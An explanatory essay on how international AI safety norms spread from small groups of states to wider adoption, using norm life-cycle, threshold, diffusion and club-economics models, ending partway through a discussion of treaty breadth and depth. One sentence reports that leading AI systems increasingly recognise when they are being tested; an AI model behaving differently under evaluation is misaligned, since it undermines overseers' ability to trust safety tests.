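# How international AI safety norms spread from small groups of states to worldwide adoption

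## What is an AI safety norm, and what counts as success in spreading one?

International AI safety norms are shared expectations about how states and companies should build, test, release and use artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. A norm may be a single sentence in a summit declaration or a long, legally binding text. Governments have been writing such texts since about 2019, at first mainly in groups that choose their own members, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7, and then increasingly at the United Nations, where every member state has a seat. A small group can usually agree sooner and on more, but in a forum that includes every state, none can complain that it was left out of making the rule. How well either approach works depends on what counts as success and on diffusion, the process by which one actor's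 adoption of a norm makes adoption by others more likely.

### Norms, soft law and treaties

Political scientists broadly agree that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", according to *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). Identity matters because an actor feels pressure to follow a norm when it wants to belong to a group, such as responsible nuclear powers or serious AI developers, whose members expect the behaviour of one another. So nobody can create a norm just by announcing it. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) gives the example of Washington's campaign against hacking for commercial gain, in which a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

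The clearest example of an AI safety norm is probably the expectation that a company test a powerful new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Most countries have no law requiring this, but a leading developer that skipped the tests would have to explain itself, and that need to explain is good evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink reason the same way about land mines, arguing that when the United States explained why it had to keep its mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them. Norms can also form without a written text. *Norms*, an encyclopaedia entry by Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), describes research by Bode and Huelss on autonomous weapons, where the habits of developing, testing and fielding them can settle what counts as appropriate without public debate or a legal code.

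When states or companies write an expectation down, they choose how firmly to bind themselves. Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as the OECD's 2019 AI Principles. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, is legally binding on the states that ratify it. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat how binding an obligation is, how precise it is, and whether the parties delegate authority to a third party as separate dimensions. A voluntary code can therefore specify exactly what a developer should do before a release, even though a binding treaty may be worded so loosely that it changes little.

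### Clubs and universal forums

A club is a group that chooses its members and sets rules among them. The G7 is one, and in 2023 it issued a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. A universal forum, such as the UN General Assembly, allows every state to take part on formally equal terms. The General Assembly passed its first general resolution on AI in March 2024. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for governing AI, notes that clubs can often move faster because their members already tend to agree. Formal equality does not guarantee that every state takes part. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) observes that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant international work on AI.

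Some bodies fit neither box neatly. The host of an AI summit decides whom to invite, so the series has behaved like a club whose membership changes from one meeting to the next, and both the OECD and the Council of Europe let outsiders join texts that members took the lead in writing. For a state that joins late, the right to sign is a different thing from a hand in the drafting. The main forums, in the order of their first major AI text, are these:

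- OECD, May 2019: a club of mostly rich democracies agrees on non-binding AI Principles.
- UNESCO, November 2021: the member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
- G7, October 2023: seven large industrial democracies and the EU publish the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers.
- AI summits, from November 2023: governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park, then Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).
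- UN General Assembly, March 2024: all member states accept a resolution on AI, and in July 2026 the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in Geneva.
- Council of Europe, May 2024: a human rights organisation of 46 states adopts a binding convention on AI, which non-members may join.

### Principles, procedures and prohibitions

AI safety norms also differ in what they require. A general principle states an aim, such as making AI safe. A procedure prescribes steps, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious incidents to an authority. A prohibition rules something out, and the usual example is that no AI system should control the launch of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

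On a strict reading, many of the principles are not norms. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, argues that a norm needs a sense of "ought", a defined actor and a specific behaviour. "AI systems should be robust and secure" has the "ought" but doesn't specify who must do what. Finnemore distinguishes principles from norms in the same way. Diplomats, however, use "norm" for both, and a definition that excluded principles would exclude much of what governments have so far agreed about AI. The looser usage is harmless as long as readers remember that a principle alone may require little of anyone.

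That vagueness is also why principles spread easily. Finnemore points out that governments like agreeing on principles because the wording lets them fudge their obligations, whereas specifying who must do what invites scrutiny. Yet Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument from earlier research that clear, specific norms are more likely to be effective. The two claims are compatible, because governments can sign on to a norm without changing their conduct. Together, they suggest that removing the specifics from an AI norm may be the quickest way to spread it, but would also make it less likely to change what governments do.

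Procedures face a more practical obstacle, because a government that promises to have models tested needs people who can test them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A state without that expertise can sign in good faith and still be unable to have the models tested. On the other hand, each model a developer tests is a gain whether or not its rivals test theirs, and a company may adopt a procedure to reassure its customers. Finnemore describes a similar pattern with the voluntary cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which spread widely in part because adopters could use it to signal their intentions and build trust in supply chains.

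The number of signatures is a poor measure of a prohibition's success. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so nearly every other government gives up nothing by promising to keep AI out of launch decisions, and the norm's value depends almost entirely on the nine. The norm may be fragile even among them. Dal Mastio and Panizza explain that actors tend to follow a norm when they expect others both to comply and to approve of compliance, but a nuclear power cannot easily check what software a rival's command system uses. One holdout or one well-founded suspicion could undo a ban, whereas one untested model would not undo a testing procedure.

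### Breadth, depth, compliance and durability

Judging whether a norm has spread successfully requires four measures. Breadth is how many states or companies have accepted the norm and how much of the relevant activity they account for, which can differ widely. Depth is how much the norm requires adopters to do that they would not otherwise do. Compliance is whether they do what it requires. Durability is whether the norm survives changes of government, crises and defections.

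The idea of depth comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996), a reply to scholars impressed by how faithfully states keep their treaties. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears hardly any wrong notes at its concerts, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money, when in fact the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to promise, so a near-perfect record of compliance may mean only that they promised what they were going to do anyway. Depth is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened with no agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the state of affairs at signing as the baseline, or projecting the earlier trend forward. In AI, such a baseline goes out of date quickly. A testing requirement that would have demanded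 real changes from large developers in 2023 may describe their ordinary practice three years later.

In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) uses Oran Young's definition of compliance, which is that actual behaviour conforms to prescribed behaviour. Simmons distinguishes this from implementation, which means passing domestic rules, and from effectiveness, which means easing the original problem. A state might pass a testing law (implementation) and its developers might run every test (compliance), but the tests might still miss the danger. The United Nations panel describes AI evaluation methods as underdeveloped and reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Measuring a rate of compliance requires counting the occasions on which somebody could have broken the norm, and a principle such as "AI should be safe" does not define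 those occasions.

Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's four signs of a robust norm: states affirm it in treaties and speeches, third parties react when somebody violates it, most actors comply, and institutions build it into their own rules. Researchers differ over what makes a norm last. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann find that the power of its challengers matters less than how deeply institutions have embedded it, while Panke and Petersohn, drawing on six case studies in security, give weight to embedding, precision, and the balance between challengers and defenders. The AI texts are too recent to show which view is right, since even the OECD's principles date only from 2019.

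These measures conflict. Finnemore predicts that a small, like-minded group will develop deeper expectations than a large one, but may leave the world with separate, competing sets of norms. Depth also makes cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty to cut them by 5 percent holds if each side can threaten two rounds of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent.

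An invented pair of norms shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and let outside experts test eight of them first. In Text A, 190 states undertake to "encourage appropriate steps towards safe AI". In Text B, five states, which between them host every frontier developer, undertake to block the release of any model that outside experts have not tested for a fixed list of dangerous abilities. A year later the results look like this:

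| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| States that accepted it | 190 | 5 |
| Frontier models covered | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Depth: extra tests required | 0 | 12 |
| Compliance | no identifiable breach | 17 of 20 models tested |
| Extra tests carried out | 0 | 9 |

Text A has more signatures and no recorded violations, but outsiders still test the same eight models as before. Text B has more than doubled the number of tests, even though developers have violated it three times. That result depends on which five states joined. If they hosted the developers of only ten of the models, four of which outsiders were already testing, Text B could add at most six tests, and developers elsewhere would gain a head start for their untested products. Text A also has some value. If two of the five governments are replaced and their successors withdraw, the shallow Text A may be the one that survives,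 and somebody may later add a procedure to it.

### Few developers, effects everywhere

The five-state pact is less far-fetched for AI than it would be for carbon emissions, because so few actors can build a frontier model. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, and companies from the two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Other estimates differ. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Measured by ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled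 chips, which may be a substantial addition. China's share is larger among finished models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, though "notable" includes many systems short of the frontier.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. All five belong to American companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at that date. Anyone with adequate hardware can also run a model whose developer has published it for download, so these labs do not control everything people do with AI. A norm about training or releasing frontier models could therefore work with a handful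 of signatories, but a norm about how people use AI would need far more.

Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm cannot achieve its goal without that state. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain produced them, so winning their support mattered more. For frontier AI, the United States and China are both critical. The G7 includes the United States but not China, so a rule that all its members kept would still miss most of what Chinese developers do. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips but has no seat at the UN, so even a text signed by every member state would leave out a government with influence over the chip supply.

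An agreement among the United States, China and a few companies could thus cover nearly all frontier development while excluding 191 of the UN's 193 members and roughly four-fifths of the world's people. The models would still affect the excluded countries. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and the harms that the United Nations panel lists, including cyberattacks, fraud and sexual deepfakes, can reach countries that have never trained a large model. Most of those countries' governments could not check for themselves whether the United States and China were complying, because they depend on systems that the panel says they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

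## How does a norm pass from a few states to most of them?

The best-known account of how a norm spreads to states that had no part in writing it is the "life cycle" that Finnemore and Sikkink set out in 1998. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to take up a new norm. If enough governments do, the norm reaches a tipping point, though many norms never get that far. Adoption then speeds up in a "norm cascade", as governments adopt the norm because many others already have. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without much thought.

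### The life cycle of a norm

Campaigners for a new norm, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, have to argue against existing norms. When the Swiss banker Henry Dunant began campaigning for the war wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859, commanders treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that sparing doctors and the wounded was compatible with their war aims. The campaign also needed an organisation to work through, so Dunant helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

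Norm entrepreneurs who work through an existing organisation are constrained by its habits. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research on the World Bank, where many economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. An AI norm's forum of origin, the body whose members first write the norm down and agree on it, presumably has a similar influence. A text that economists draft at the OECD is likely to differ from one that human rights lawyers draft at the Council of Europe, even if both groups want AI to be safe.

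Before the tipping point, governments seldom adopt a norm without a strong movement at home, but once the cascade begins, they adopt it largely because other governments have. Finnemore and Sikkink think leaders want to belong, to think well of themselves, and to have their government's legitimacy recognised abroad. Recognition abroad matters at home too, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. States that have already adopted the norm add to the pressure with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions.

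Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then much faster. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention in New York State, twenty countries had granted women the vote, all of them under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate, and countries adopted women's suffrage even without domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them great powers, went first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

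Some norms become so widely accepted that hardly anyone debates them, as with women's right to vote. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that professional training and repetition help a norm reach this stage. In AI, this may give norms that set procedures an advantage over norms that state principles. Engineers who have run the same pre-release tests on every model for ten years may come to see them as part of the job, and would probably keep running them even after everyone had forgotten which summit they came from.

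### How many states does it take, and which ones?

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. Roughly a third of states had adopted women's suffrage in 1930, and a similar share, 60 states, supported the campaign to ban landmines in May 1997. A third of today's 193 UN members is 65, so a norm that stayed inside the G7, or even the 46-member Council of Europe, would fall short. But Finnemore and Sikkink call the figure tentative and support it with only these two cases. They also concede that researchers have no theory of why norms tip and can't predict when one will.

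Some states matter more than others to a norm's spread. These include critical states, without which the norm can't achieve its goal, and states with moral standing, such as South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did without the United States. But a norm on frontier AI could spread through the rest of the world and still achieve little without the United States and China.

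A sociological model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers one explanation of tipping. It covers choices such as joining a riot or a strike, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others do the same. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten states are deciding whether to adopt an AI norm. One has a threshold of 0 and adopts unprompted, another has a threshold of 1 and adopts once one other state has, and so on up to 9. The first adoption triggers the second, those two trigger the third, and eventually all ten adopt.

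If one state becomes slightly more cautious and its threshold rises from 1 to 2, the state with threshold 0 still adopts, but no state is willing to be second, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

| Group of ten states | Thresholds | States that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One state more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
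| Cautious group, after a diplomat wins over one holdout | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

The two groups hold almost identical views, but an observer who saw only the totals would call the norm popular in the original group and a failure in the cautious one. Granovetter warns against this inference.

In the last row, a diplomat persuades one holdout to adopt by offering it something in return. This brings the number of adopters to two, even if the new adopter is the most reluctant state, with a threshold of 9. Both states with a threshold of 2 then join, which makes four, and soon all ten have adopted. Recruiting one state at the right time can therefore matter more than recruiting several later.

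Who goes first can also matter, because in Granovetter's model people can give more weight to their friends than to strangers. If one of the states with a threshold of 2 is a close ally of the first adopter and counts it twice, that state joins and the rest follow. If the first adopter is a country that nobody watches closely, the norm doesn't spread.

Friendships can stall a cascade too. In simulations of a hundred-person crowd with evenly spread thresholds, adding friendships usually cut the number of rioters from 100 to one. In a crowd where no one had a threshold of 1, friendships rarely raised the number above five or ten. A cascade is fragile when it depends on each adopter triggering the next, so other states may not follow a club's first few members.

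The model leaves out much of diplomacy. States in it can only join or decline, and in its simplest form they never leave after joining. Real governments can also negotiate a weaker text or withdraw. They can make it less risky to go first, too, by agreeing that a treaty will take effect only once a set number of states have ratified it. Many treaties have such a rule, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest using that number as a rough guide to the critical mass a norm needs.

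### Why governments copy one another

Thresholds describe how many other states a government waits for before adopting a norm, but not why their decisions matter to it. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a symposium on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four mechanisms and suggest how to test for each.

| Mechanism | Why a government adopts a policy | Evidence to look for |
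|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state or organisation uses threats, rewards or control of information | The stronger party wanted the policy, and those most dependent on it adopted |
| Competition | Rivals for investment or export markets have adopted it | Adoption follows adoption by direct economic competitors |
| Learning | Experience abroad changes its beliefs about what works | Adoption follows measurable success elsewhere |
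| Emulation | Experts, peers or admired states regard the policy as proper | Cultural or professional ties predict adoption after allowing for the other mechanisms |

The evidence in the symposium differed by policy. Developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, when their main competitors had signed them. Rich countries that cut public-sector jobs both learned from and emulated others. Their governments responded to evidence that cuts had helped other economies but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. Simmons and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a government that follows the International Monetary Fund's advice may fear losing its loan, or may believe the Fund's economists.

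How a norm spreads probably affects how deeply states commit to it and how long it lasts. A government that adopts an AI norm under pressure has little reason to keep it once the pressure ends. Competition can spread a safety rule when companies must meet it to sell in a large market such as the EU. It can also weaken such rules, since a country that attracts developers by waiving tests gives its rivals a reason to waive theirs.

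Learning is harder for AI safety than for economic policy, because when a safety test works, the result may be that nothing happens. A finance ministry can compare growth rates before and after a reform, but nobody can easily count the attacks that a pre-release test prevented. If governments can't learn from visible results, they may rely more on emulation.

### Adapting a norm to local beliefs

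Later adopters often rewrite a norm instead of simply accepting or refusing it. *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004) calls this localisation, the reshaping of a foreign norm to fit local beliefs and institutions. It compares two proposals that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) debated in the 1990s, one of which succeeded after local thinkers had reworked it.

That proposal grew out of "common security", a European idea that adversaries should seek safety together, through openness and arms control, instead of relying on deterrence. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders called for an Asian security body modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. ASEAN governments were wary because the idea came from outsiders and because the European model included binding obligations and intrusive verification. ASEAN preferred informal cooperation.

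A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then worked with Western scholars on a version called "cooperative security". It still called for including every country and rejected deterrence, but it dropped the legalistic measures and the link between regional security and domestic politics. The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994. China, Russia and the United States all joined, but the forum had no secretariat and its confidence-building measures were voluntary.

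The other proposal, "flexible engagement", came from Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, after the financial crisis of 1997. He wanted ASEAN members to discuss one another's domestic affairs openly when these affected their neighbours. The idea drew on Western thinking about human rights and humanitarian intervention, and fellow ministers saw him as an agent of the West. In July 1998 he dropped the term. ASEAN did create an informal economic peer review and a three-minister crisis group, but told the group to stay out of members' internal affairs.

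The preferences of powerful states cannot explain these outcomes. ASEAN accepted cooperative security, which Washington initially opposed, and rejected flexible engagement, which was closer to what the United States and the EU wanted. Acharya attributes the outcomes to conditions within ASEAN. The policy of keeping outside powers out of the region had already lost support when cooperative security challenged it, and cooperative security offered ASEAN a larger role in Asia. A respected local network also supported cooperative security, while only a couple of prominent politicians backed flexible engagement. All these differences favoured cooperative security, so two cases from one organisation cannot show which mattered most.

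Localisation won acceptance for cooperative security but also caused dilution, the loss of depth in a norm's text as more parties come in. The Asian version left out the binding obligations and verification that made the European model demanding. A government could dilute an AI testing norm in the same way by accepting the tests but refusing to let outsiders see the results. Acharya argues that familiarity with a localised norm may weaken resistance and eventually allow deeper change, though this is not guaranteed.

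### Resistance and rival norms

Theories of norm contestation deal with disputes over what a norm means, whether it applies, and whose norm should prevail. Acharya complains that early scholarship on norms tended to treat resistance to "universal" norms as illegitimate or immoral. The ministers who blocked flexible engagement had a serious defence of non-interference. Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, said it was the reason no two ASEAN members had fought each other since the organisation's founding. Malaysia's Abdullah Badawi added that members already raised difficult subjects with one another, but quietly. States that defend an existing norm also have a procedural advantage in a body that decides by consensus, because they can block a change just by withholding their agreement.

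Petrova argues that norms can take off because great powers oppose them, citing the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as the main examples. Such a campaign is better suited to a norm that does some good without the great powers' participation than to a limit on frontier models.

In AI, governments also promote rival norms. Tripathi (2025), in the master's thesis *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, examines how the United States, the EU, China and several middle powers compete in the bodies that write technical standards. Tripathi concludes that democracies have put rights language into most new AI standards, while more authoritarian proposals persist in areas such as surveillance. Many of the negotiations are private, and the thesis relies on public documents without interviews, so it is better evidence of what governments proposed than of why others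 agreed.

### Why diffusion is hard to prove

Researchers have studied norms that succeeded more than norms that failed. Acharya observes that scholars have often sought out cases of fundamental change. Finnemore and Sikkink discuss one failure, the temperance movement, which many suffrage campaigners also helped to organise. It never reached a tipping point, so it cannot show what happens after one. To test the one-third estimate, researchers would have to look for norms that stalled after a third of states had adopted them.

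Even rapid adoption may involve no diffusion. The null hypothesis of Simmons and colleagues is that each government decides independently. Governments may also respond separately to the same event. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two governments that issued AI guidelines a year later may have been reacting to it while paying little attention to each other. An analyst who claims diffusion has to show that the earlier decision made the later one more likely.

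Another difficulty is that, according to Downs and colleagues, states often promise what they would have done anyway. If 60 states adopted a norm requiring developers to test frontier models, but 50 of them had no frontier developers and eight already required the tests, only two would have to change anything. Counting all 60 adopters would still suggest that a cascade had begun.

Governments can also formally adopt a norm without practising it because they accept obligations that they cannot carry out. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the norm appealed even to governments that lacked the resources to implement it, and they do not attribute the gap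 to bad faith. In Granovetter's model, adoption without implementation still raises the number of adopters that other states see, so a norm could pass its tipping point and spread to most of the world with very little change in what states do.

National AI policies raise all these problems. In *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, Harrison (2024) compared official EU and US documents on AI ethics from 2018 to 2023. Harrison coded them by theme, put them on a timeline, and looked for the steps by which EU ideas might have reached the United States, including through the OECD. The US documents had moved substantially towards the EU's approach, particularly its idea of "trustworthy AI", though the United States had still not adopted a binding framework. Harrison attributes the change to emulation and competition.

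This is reasonable evidence that the language converged, but weaker evidence that the EU caused it. The study covers only two governments, and both took part in the OECD's work, so some of the shared wording could have come from joint drafting. Harrison also set out to measure the EU's influence on the United States, so the study could easily miss influence in the other direction. A stronger test would compare many countries with different ties to the EU, and check what their regulators and developers did before and after each government adopted its policy.

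## Why start with a small group, and what happens when it admits more members?

A norm can spread to most of the world and still have little effect, so its proponents have to decide before it spreads how many states should help write it. Under a club-first strategy, a small group of states agrees on a norm and then extends it to others. The formal argument for this is that a few willing states can agree on a stricter rule than all states could, and can keep most of that strictness if they admit newcomers carefully. Economists and political scientists developed the argument mainly for trade and climate change, and still disagree about much of it.

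### The cost of large numbers

Any two governments in a negotiation may want a side deal before they sign. Seven governments form 21 such pairs, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. In *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, Falkner (2015) adds that a small group has fewer national circumstances to accommodate and can meet in private, where negotiators posture less. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all the participants failed to produce a treaty. Leaders of the main emitters, including the United States, China and India, then met informally and agreed on an accord.

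That accord was a short political statement, much less than the treaty that many had hoped for. A smaller group makes bargaining easier, but it doesn't change what governments want, and Falkner doubts that clubs can overcome the deeper obstacles to an ambitious climate agreement. Advocates also disagree about how small a club should be, and the proposals Falkner reviews range from two members to about twenty.

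There were also good reasons to want many members. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, recalls that after 1945 the United States opposed bilateral and discriminatory arrangements, which were thought to give powerful states more leverage over weak ones. Bodies such as the International Monetary Fund had entry requirements, but poorer states could hope to meet them. A small group can also work inside a large forum. The Copenhagen leaders met at a UN conference, and their accord later became part of the UN climate agreements.

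### Admitting the keenest states first

Most multilateral organisations start small and grow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this can be a rational design. The states most willing to cooperate set a demanding rule, then admit other states as their willingness grows. Downs and colleagues expect such an organisation to reach deeper cooperation than one that begins with many members.

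Suppose that ten states are negotiating a common rule on testing AI models, with strictness running from 0 (no rule) to 10. State 1 would like level 1, state 2 would like level 2, and so on, and each prefers levels closer to its favourite. Suppose also that a winning majority moves the rule only as far as its most reluctant member wants. The starting group then makes a large difference:

- If all ten negotiate and each has a veto, they agree on level 1, because state 1 must consent.
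- If all ten decide by majority vote, states 5 to 10 supply the six votes needed and the result is level 5.
- If states 8, 9 and 10 start alone and decide by majority, states 9 and 10 can pass level 9.

The three founders now admit the other states one at a time, starting with the most eager, and each new member can vote to change the rule. The table compares a simple majority with the two-thirds majority that Downs and colleagues use in their model.

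| Members | Votes needed (majority) | Rule | Votes needed (two-thirds) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 8–10 | 2 of 3 | 9 | 2 of 3 | 9 |
| State 7 joins | 3 of 4 | 9 | 3 of 4 | 9 |
| State 6 joins | 3 of 5 | 8 | 4 of 5 | 9 |
| State 5 joins | 4 of 6 | 8 | 4 of 6 | 8 |
| State 4 joins | 4 of 7 | 7 | 5 of 7 | 8 |
| State 3 joins | 5 of 8 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 8 |
| State 2 joins | 5 of 9 | 6 | 6 of 9 | 7 |
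| State 1 joins | 6 of 10 | 6 | 7 of 10 | 7 |

Under majority voting, starting small gains almost nothing, since the rule finishes at 6, compared with 5 if all ten states had started together. The two-thirds requirement keeps it at 7. If any change needs unanimous consent, the rule stays at 9, because states 9 and 10 can each block a reduction. Of the three voting requirements, unanimity therefore produces the weakest rule when all ten states start together and the strictest when the keenest start first.

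Waiting to admit a state also helps. If state 5 joined only after it had come to prefer level 9, the six-member club that decides by two-thirds majority would still have its original rule.

However, real clubs may not admit the keenest candidates first. According to Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, geopolitical alignment is the main predictor of who gets into international organisations, ahead of economic policy or the quality of government, and allies get in faster and on easier terms. If the founders in the example admitted states 1 to 4 first because they were allies, the majority-vote rule would drop to 4 instead of 7 once the seventh member joined.

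The example also assumes that states will join. States 1 and 2 would rather have no rule than one at level 5, and no vote can force a sovereign state to sign. But the club will carry on without an outsider, so the outsider's choice is only whether to join. It may join to gain members-only benefits or a vote on future rules, or stay out if it can enjoy the results without sharing the burden.

### Why agreements without penalties stay small

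*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so each member stays only as long as staying serves its interests. Two models, one of them a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate, lead Barrett to the same pessimistic conclusion about how much such treaties can achieve.

In a simple model, ten identical countries each choose how much effort to put into cutting pollution. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, and a country makes *e* units at a cost of e²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. Members of a club count the benefits to one another, so in a club of *m* countries each makes *m* units. If one leaves, each remaining member cuts its effort to *m* − 1 units.

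| Countries in the club | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no club, each country gets 9.5. In a club of all ten, each would get 50, but any one country could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed. Members of a four-country club would also gain by leaving, so the largest stable club has three members, who are indifferent between staying and leaving. Adding more countries to the world doesn't change this limit.

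Actual treaties are much larger. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average membership of an international environmental agreement at 25 countries. One explanation is that large treaties require little of their members, which would fit what Downs and colleagues found about compliance. Another is that the simplest models omit too much. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds world markets for goods and fuel and finds that stable agreements can be considerably larger, although the extra members don't lead to deeper cuts in emissions.

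Payments might hold a larger club together. In the model in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025), a club without payments has at most three members. If members can pay individual outsiders, the club grows to half of all countries, and if outsiders can pay too, every country may join.

The economist William Nordhaus is more sceptical of payments, because countries can keep renegotiating who gets what. Suppose three countries divide a gain of 300 equally, and any two can change the division. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on.

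### Charging outsiders for staying out

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes penalties instead. Each club member would keep its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff ignores how much carbon went into each product because its main purpose is to get countries to join. A duty on carbon content alone would miss most of a country's emissions, such as those from coal power it uses domestically.

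In one example, the other high-income countries have already joined a club with a $25 carbon price. With no tariff on outsiders, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out, but would gain $36.7 billion as a member by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

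Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of about 2 percent brought in every region, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left some regions outside. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price but the penalty for staying out doesn't, so a given tariff can sustain the agreement only up to a certain carbon price.

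Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which had no such tariff. That coalition collapsed in every simulation.

These results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but a large exporter might ignore the amendment, and the model can't show what would happen next. The club could also be unfair to poor countries, which have contributed less to climate change and have less money to address it. Nordhaus would let the poorest stay out until their incomes rose. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes giving developing countries with low emissions until 2055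 to reach net zero and allowing lower tariffs on those that don't join, but it offers the largest emitters neither concession.

Penalties aren't purely theoretical, since the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-members.

### Does admitting more states have to weaken the rule?

In the ten-state example, every member had to accept the same level of strictness. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this assumption produces the apparent conflict between breadth and depth. Many treaties set different obligations for different members. A reluctant state can then promise much less than the keen states. The keen states have no reason to relax their own limits, because doing so wouldn't make the treaty more attractive to the reluctant state.

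In Gilligan's numerical example, five states pollute. Without a treaty, states 1 to 4 would each emit 1 unit and state 5 would emit 2. State 1 proposes the treaty's terms.

| | State 1 | States 2–4, each | State 5 | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without state 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

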